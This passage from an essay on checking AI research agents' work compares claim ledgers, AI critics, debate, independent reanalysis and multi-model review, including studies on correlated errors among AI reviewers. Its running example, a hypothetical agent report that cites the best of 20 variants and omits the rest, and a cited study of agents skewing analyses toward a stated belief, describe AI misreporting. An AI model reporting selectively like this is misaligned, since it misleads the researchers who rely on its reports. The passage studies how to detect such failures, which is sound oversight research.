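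The program mainly confirms that files exist. It checks scores only if the agreed list requires it, and then only against a range. In one example, the range for a measure of error is 0 to 5, so a poor score of 4.9 would pass, as would an excellent 0.1. Chen also leaves comparisons between runs outside the system's scope. The penalty-training report would pass both checks, because the winning run exists, finished normally and scored 76 percent.

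*From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a more detailed record, in which each entry states a claim, the conditions under which it holds, what would disprove it and which experiments support it. A further tool, ARATest, adds an automated check of whether the evidence passes. For penalty training, the conditions might read "one model, one test, one run, best of 20 variants", and a rerun that scored no higher than 71 percent would count against the claim. Either detail would have helped the researcher before she spent two weeks of computing. The format also has a place for abandoned directions, which most reports omit.

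Someone still has to write these entries, and if the agent does, they are another report by the agent. A reviewer also has to judge whether the automatic check tests the claim. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that existing tools for tracking experiments record what a system ran but not why a claim is correct. Rerunning the same steps doesn't settle whether the claim is correct, because the model may make different choices the second time.

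A link can also lead to the wrong evidence, such as the result of a different run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could trace misplaced numbers in agents' papers because the benchmark's organisers had published every agent's complete working folder. Many of these mistakes would go undetected if a ledger were used only to check that a number appears in the linked file, so the ledger also has to identify the method, the measure and the run.

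Omissions are the hardest problem for a ledger built around claims, because a result that the report leaves out has no entry. A ledger for the penalty-training page could have just one line, which correctly ties the 76 percent to its run. A ledger that lists every run and notes whether the report mentions it would be more informative. The researcher would then see 19 lines marked "not reported" without opening any logs.

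### Scoring a summary by what it predicts

Bowkis and colleagues propose testing whether a summary preserves what the original research found. One agent would condense a large body of research into a few new papers, which they call a "compactification". A separate agent would read only those papers and try to predict the conclusions of the original work. The better its predictions, the higher the score. They suggest that developers could train agents to produce better compactifications. They present this as future research and report no test of it.

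The same idea applies to the penalty-training report, here with invented numbers. Suppose the second AI reads the page and has to give the probability that each of the other 19 variants beat the original model. It reads in the heading that the method substantially improves honesty, so it answers 70 percent for each. Only two of them did. A standard score for such forecasts squares the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not) and averages the results. Zero is perfect, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. These forecasts score 0.45, so the second AI would have done better by answering 50 percent every time than by relying on the report.

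If the report had included the line "3 scored higher, 12 about the same and 5 lower", the second AI could have answered 2 in 19, or about 11 percent, for each, which scores 0.09. Unlike a ledger, this test penalises the report for what it leaves out, even though all its numbers are correct.

The result depends on what the second AI has to predict. In the example, it predicts the scores of individual variants, whereas Bowkis and colleagues propose having it predict the conclusions of the original research. If the agent had concluded that penalty training improves honesty, a summary that repeated this would score well. The test measures how faithfully a summary represents the research, so any mistakes in the research would pass into the summary. As with the sample of logs, someone other than the agent that wrote the summary should choose the questions, because if they cover only the main findings,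 the agent can leave out everything else without losing points.

Condensing a large body of research would also leave people with fewer papers to check, which is part of its appeal for Bowkis and colleagues. They suggest it would reduce the problem of related errors in large collections too. But if all the original papers depend on the same false assumption, an accurate summary will depend on it as well.

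The second AI also isn't the intended reader. It might infer from the words "other configurations were less effective" that most variants had failed, while a busy researcher might read past them. It might also already know about similar experiments and predict the results without learning much from the summary. Developers who trained agents on this score could end up with summaries that work well for other AI systems but poorly for people. They could check for this by asking researchers to make the same predictions from some of the summaries.

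## Do adversarial second opinions help?

A link from a claim to its evidence shows the reader only evidence that the first report cites. An adversarial second opinion could lead her to other evidence, because the reviewer's task is to find what is wrong with the report. The laboratory in the penalty-training example could arrange a second opinion in several ways.

A critic, either a colleague or another AI, could read the report and list its faults. The researcher would read the list alongside the report and decide which objections matter. A good critic would ask how many variants the agent tried and whether the winning one just answers "I don't know" more often.

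Two AIs could debate whether penalty training makes the model more honest. Over several rounds, each would argue its side and attack the other's, and then the researcher would decide which was right.

Another option is an independent reanalysis. A second agent would get the research question and the data from all 20 variants, but not the first report, so the first agent's emphasis couldn't influence its conclusion. The researcher would then compare the two accounts.

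### What a critic adds

Early experiments with AI critics were encouraging. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI had language models write critiques of summaries, pointing out inaccuracies and important missing information. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports that people who saw the critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than they found unaided. The critiques of missing information are especially promising because a critic that can compare a summary with its source can notice omissions that someone reading only the summary can't. But the number of flaws found doesn't show how often critiques make people doubt sound parts of a summary.

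A later test, *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), used exam questions that the AI answered better than the human participants. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, a small model got 46 percent right. People who criticised its answers reached 53 percent, and people who criticised AI critiques of those answers reached 56 percent, about 9 points above the AI critiques themselves. So people can sometimes judge work that is better than they could have produced. But people at the later stages also had more attempts at each question to compare, which could account for some of the gain.

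Kirgis and colleagues used AI critics on open-ended research, which, unlike exam questions, has no known answers. Each of their agents could send its draft to a subagent that received only the draft and a conference review form. In fifteen rounds of revision, this critic never recommended acceptance. The human experts also rejected both papers, so the critic's verdicts appear to have been right.

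That is weaker evidence for the critic than it seems. A critic that rejects everything would also have rejected all fifteen drafts, and a rejection is informative only if the critic rejects good papers less often. Because both papers were weak, Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether the critic recognised quality or simply rejected everything. A useful comparison would be to give the same critic the human researchers' own papers on the two questions.

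The critic's written objections are better evidence than its verdicts. It objected that the persona paper relied on hand-picked traits, and that the other paper drew a general negative conclusion from six hand-designed statistics. The human experts made much the same objections. But a long list of faults will overlap with an expert's list partly because it is long, and the critic mixed the damning problems with many minor ones. The agents then gave them all similar weight, as a researcher in a hurry might.

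Human reviewers aren't a perfect standard either. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. Even with better test papers, one expert's verdict would be an unreliable measure of whether an AI critic was right.

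### Two sides before a human judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

Early results on debate depended on whether the debaters had information the judge lacked. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a source text that the judge couldn't. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. In studies where the debaters had no such advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

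A researcher with a one-page report is in a similar position to Khan's judges, as long as the debaters can read the run log. If the debaters have only the report, neither can mention the other 19 scores.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared debate with a single AI adviser. They asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether specific claims about it were true. In the debates, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false. In the other sessions, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. The AIs cited sources, and participants could question them over three rounds.

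Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with the single adviser. Each figure covers 448 sessions. The 10-point difference in final accuracy came mainly from people with mainstream views. Among sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

The sessions with a single adviser also show what happens when someone who has already made up her mind gets a second opinion. The table gives the share of judges who ended up with the right answer.

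| Judge's first answer | Adviser argued for the right answer | Adviser argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 89.6% | 49.3% |
| Wrong | 74.7% | 18.9% |

A correct dissenter persuaded three quarters of the judges who were wrong, but a mistaken one also persuaded half of the judges who were right to change their answer. If these rates held generally, objections would improve accuracy on average only if more than about 40 percent of them were right.

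This is a problem for a critic instructed to object to everything. Suppose four out of five reports are sound, a researcher initially believes all of them, and a critic argues against every one. She starts out right 80 percent of the time and, if she responds like these judges, ends up right 54 percent of the time. Researchers may well be harder than the judges to talk out of a correct view about their own field, but an AI critic today probably argues better than GPT-4o did.

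Among people with mainstream views, judges gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 8.6 percent of debate sessions, compared with 22.9 percent of single-adviser sessions. Debate also made the judges' stated confidence more accurate. Their average squared error was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with the single adviser. With the single adviser, judges would have done better by answering 50 percent every time, which scores 0.25.

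Carro and colleagues ran a newer test with stronger debaters. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges were members of the public, about half of whom started with a false general belief about the topic.

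Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate, a statistically significant gain, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent with a single adviser. But each question had only two options, so judges who ignored the debate and guessed at random would also have improved, from 41 to about 50 percent. The published percentages imply 92 judges in the debate group, so the 57.6 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points and is not clearly better than guessing. The two groups' final accuracy differed by about 9 points, which is within the margin of error of about 15. The results are consistent with those of the larger study by Rahman and colleagues but add less support than the rise from 41 to 58 percent suggests.

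Judges who were more confident after the debate were also more often right. In the pooled results, keeping only judgments with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61 to 75 percent, but only 28 percent of judgments met that threshold. Combining several people's votes also helped, but having them discuss the question after the debate did not.

A laboratory with too many reports for people to judge might let an AI judge the debates, but this worked less reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that could be chance. Rahman and colleagues had been more optimistic about AI judges. In their study, AI judges that played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs scored 78.5 percent, higher than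 the human judges.

All these debates also had a correct side, but in a debate about research results, both sides can be wrong. Two debaters might argue about whether a rise from 71 to 76 percent is large enough to matter without asking whether the test measures honesty, so a judge who picked the better argument would settle a question of little importance.

### Starting again from the data

Even a critical reader can't find some problems from the report alone. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) show this for the choices made in a statistical analysis in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. To test whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, for example, an analyst must decide, among other things, how to measure immigration, which countries to include and what else to adjust for, and different defensible choices can lead to opposite answers.

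Miao and colleagues gave AI agents four such questions, each with a fixed dataset. A short paragraph in each agent's instructions stated either a belief, such as that immigration weakens support for welfare, or its opposite. All the agents were told to analyse the data rigorously, and none was told to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report.

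The reported results leaned towards the stated beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72 percent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who analysed the same survey. A smaller gap appeared even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that no real relationship remained.

According to the logs, the two sides found nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as they tried different models, and at the end each side tended to report a result that fitted its belief better than its average result did. When simple models linked immigration to slightly lower support for welfare, an agent on one side took this as evidence of an effect, while an agent on the other attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Either response could be reasonable. A researcher who tells her agent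 that she is fairly sure penalty training works may prompt it to behave similarly.

Reviewers passed most of these reports. An AI reviewer from a different company found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 (86 percent). People with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields then examined 40 of them, with three people reviewing each report, and a majority passed 31 (78 percent). The reviewers saw a structured summary of each analysis, about as detailed as a typical publication, but not the other 99 models, so nothing they read showed that the analysis had been selected.

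The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports, which Miao and colleagues count as moderate agreement. But if the AI passed about 86 percent of these reports too, it would be expected to agree with the human majority on about 28 of them even if it chose which ones to pass at random. So this comparison offers little evidence that the AI recognised the analyses the human experts distrusted.

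As a remedy, Miao and colleagues propose Agentic Bootstrap, a method that runs the analysis many times to see where the reported result falls. Agents with opposing beliefs, and some with none, analyse the same data, and the system logs every model they try. An AI reviewer discards models with major errors. The results of the remaining models form a distribution of what an analyst could reasonably have reported.

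A reported result's position in that distribution is its m-value, short for "multiverse value". It is twice the share of analyses with a result at least as high as the reported one, or at least as low, whichever share is smaller. Suppose agents reanalyse the penalty-training data in 200 defensible ways, varying which questions count and how to score "I don't know". If only four of the 200 analyses match or exceed the reported five-point gain, the m-value is 2 × 4/200, or 0.04. The researcher would learn that the gain depends heavily on how the first agent chose to analyse the data. The ordinary p-value can't show this, because it treats the analysis as fixed and accounts only for how much the result could vary with different data.

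For the immigration question, 4,392 analyses passed the review, at a total cost of about $100. Their estimates ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one, and 71 percent were negative. Miao and colleagues then placed the human researchers' results in this distribution. If people had picked reasonable analyses at random, 5 percent of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05. In fact, 13.5 percent of all their results did, and 40 percent of the statistically significant ones.

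A low m-value is a reason to examine a result more closely, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong. The best analysis may be an unusual one, for example because it corrects for a problem that most analysts overlook. The distribution depends on which methods the agents try, and about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never used. Rebuilding the distribution with another company's model gave very similar m-values. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign that the measure is robust. It may be, but two models that tend to analyze data in the same ways would also produce similar m-values.

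### Trying to break the claim

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, want agents to actively look for ways a claim could fail. They suggest that journals require authors to submit an analysis that others can run, and encourage reviewers to have an agent try to refute its main conclusion. Such attempts used to take researchers too much time, but Fa and Culjak argue that agents have made it easier to test a positive result as well as to produce one. Reanalysing old data still can't reveal a flaw in the data itself.

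A researcher could start trying to refute the honesty claim about penalty training by giving the winning copy questions that the original model answers correctly. If the copy now answers "I don't know" to many of them, that counts against the claim. This test produces new evidence, whereas a critic's objection only raises the possibility that such evidence exists.

Fa and Culjak support their case with a small demonstration. They had one agent look for a link between vitamin D and depression in an American health survey, and another look for evidence of no link. The first found that depression scores fell by 0.045 points for every additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood (95 percent confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068). The second reported essentially no effect.

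They describe these results as conflicting, but the second agent gave its estimate per unit. Converted to 10 units, its interval runs from a fall of 0.050 points to a rise of 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was less precise. The two reports still read as contradictory, which shows that a second opinion can suggest a disagreement that isn't in the data. The demonstration may therefore be a better example of framing than of conflicting evidence.

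Fa and Culjak test only this problem, not their remedy. As evidence that AI can look for refutations, they cite POPPER, which Huang and colleagues presented in 2025. The system designs a series of tests that a hypothesis could fail and combines their results while limiting false positives. It judged hypotheses about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians and much faster. But POPPER works with existing databases, so it can't yet do the new experiments that they consider essential.

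### Reviewers that share mistakes

The main objection to all of these methods is that a second AI with similar training may make the same mistakes as the first. If the first AI treats a higher test score as greater honesty because researchers commonly write that way, a second AI that learned from the same papers may not notice the error.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

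Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models' answers. A grader gives credit for a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models weaker than itself. It also marks down correct answers to questions it gets wrong, so a model reviewing a good report could reject the best part.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses where the better one was known. The models chose correctly 92 percent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

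At that accuracy, a second model would catch 92 percent of the first one's mistakes if their errors were unrelated, but only about 40 percent if their errors had a correlation of 0.56. A laboratory could still catch some errors by having one of these models check another, but it would be badly wrong to treat their agreement as near-certainty.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. In general, *n* judges with an average error correlation of *r* provide as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. The nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6. When all nine gave the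 same answer, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

In Kohli's main test, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single model 71.8 percent. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The answers counted as correct there were the majority views of 100 people, so some of the models' shared errors may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

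Models also tend to share errors on professional questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so on about 14 percent of questions the vote failed even though at least one model had the correct answer. This is a reason for researchers to read the dissenting reviews instead of counting votes.

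Models also share omissions. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven medical AI systems on difficult patient cases, and all seven missed the same hidden second fracture on a hip X-ray. The paper concludes that in such cases "asking a second vendor is not really a second opinion". Across all cases, though, pairs of systems agreed on 74 percent of verdicts, compared with the 67 percent expected if their failures had been independent, so their failures were less correlated overall than this example suggests.

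The correlations also vary with the subject. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, though some outcomes had probably leaked into the training data, which may have distorted the figures. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), by contrast, four models from different families were unanimously wrong on none of 530 mathematics problems and on only 6 of 198 hard science questions. Two of those six were marking errors. In the other four, the models shared a convention or modelling assumption, and an extra reviewer of the same type is least likely to notice that kind of mistake.

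Marking errors may also inflate the correlations for the best models. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. A model that is right 92 percent of the time makes few real errors, so a few questions with wrong official answers could account for many of its apparent errors. Hossain and colleagues found that random marking errors barely changed their result for weaker models, but that finding may not hold for the strongest.

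### Choosing reviewers that differ

The usual reply is to choose reviewers that differ from the first agent in developer, method and access to data. Using another developer's model seems to help least. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models' errors had a correlation of 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a small open one lowered the correlation to 0.07. The table shows the effect on majority votes for two sets of questions, one about the quality of responses and one about their safety.

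| Panel | Judges | Equivalent independent judges (quality set) | Majority right, quality | Majority right, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| All leading models | 6 | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| Small open models | 5 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| Leading and small models together | 11 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The mixed panel had the most independent information but was the most accurate panel only on the safety questions. Small models make different errors partly because they make many more of them. A weak critic might raise an objection that a strong one misses, but the researcher would have to pick it out from many bad ones.

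Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to choose a second model. They compared the text of 38 models by compressing two models' answers together and measuring how much space this saved, which indicates how much structure the answers share. Pairs with less shared structure also had fewer wrong answers in common on other tests, even among models of similar ability. The excess of shared errors over chance was about half as large in the most different fifth of pairs as in the most similar fifth. But the relationship was weak for individual pairs, and even the most different ones shared more errors than chance would produce.

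Diversity also affected how AI judges responded to one another in the study by Carro and colleagues. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 percent. In panels of different models playing people of different backgrounds, the figures were 11.1 percent for correct answers and 27.8 percent for wrong ones. Discussion therefore helped the mixed panels and, if anything, hurt the uniform ones. Gusev and Bernal Neira had a fresh agent review every result their swarms produced. A fresh agent's review isn't biased by having done the earlier work, but if the agent runs on the same model, it will tend to miss the same errors.

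None of these studies isolated the effect of giving a reviewer a different method or more data, but there are good reasons to think this matters more than which company made the model. The reviewers who passed most of the forking-paths reports included people as well as an AI from another company, and none of them could see the discarded analyses. Even a mediocre reviewer with the table of 20 scores could point out that 17 of the variants didn't help. A rerun of the winning variant is even more independent, because its score doesn't depend on what any reviewer believes about penalties.

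### When the critic steers the reader

A critic's report is also an AI's account of the evidence, so its emphasis can steer the reader just as the first report's can. A small feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggested that a detailed AI critique of a scientific paper can cover a lot of evidence and also influence which issues human supervisors focus on.

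Suppose a critic lists ten faults in the penalty-training page, starting with the chart's unlabelled axis and missing error bars. All ten are real, but the list doesn't mention the other variants. The researcher asks the agent to fix the chart, and the page now looks more trustworthy because it has been reviewed. She is then less likely to ask about the other variants, which matter more. Software that left a faint cancer unmarked may have reassured readers of mammograms in a similar way.

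An AI can also check the critic. In 2025, the organisers of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, used a system that flagged vague comments, misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks in reviews. Another check, so far a proposal, would compare a reviewer's written comments with their rating to find reviews where the two don't match. Neither check would flag the list of ten faults, since every comment on it is specific, correct and polite.

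The results on debate suggest letting the first agent answer its critic, because people who heard only one side were easier to mislead. The researcher could also write down her own doubts before reading the critique. The laboratory could require the critic to rank its objections and name a test that would settle each one, such as rerunning the best variant with a new random seed. She could then test the objections instead of only deciding which agent to believe.

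Experimenters could measure how much a critic steers its readers by giving researchers the same report with one of two accurate critiques, or with none. One critique would lead with the missing variants and the other with the chart. If researchers who read the critique that led with the chart put more money into penalty training than those who read no critique, an accurate second opinion would have done harm.
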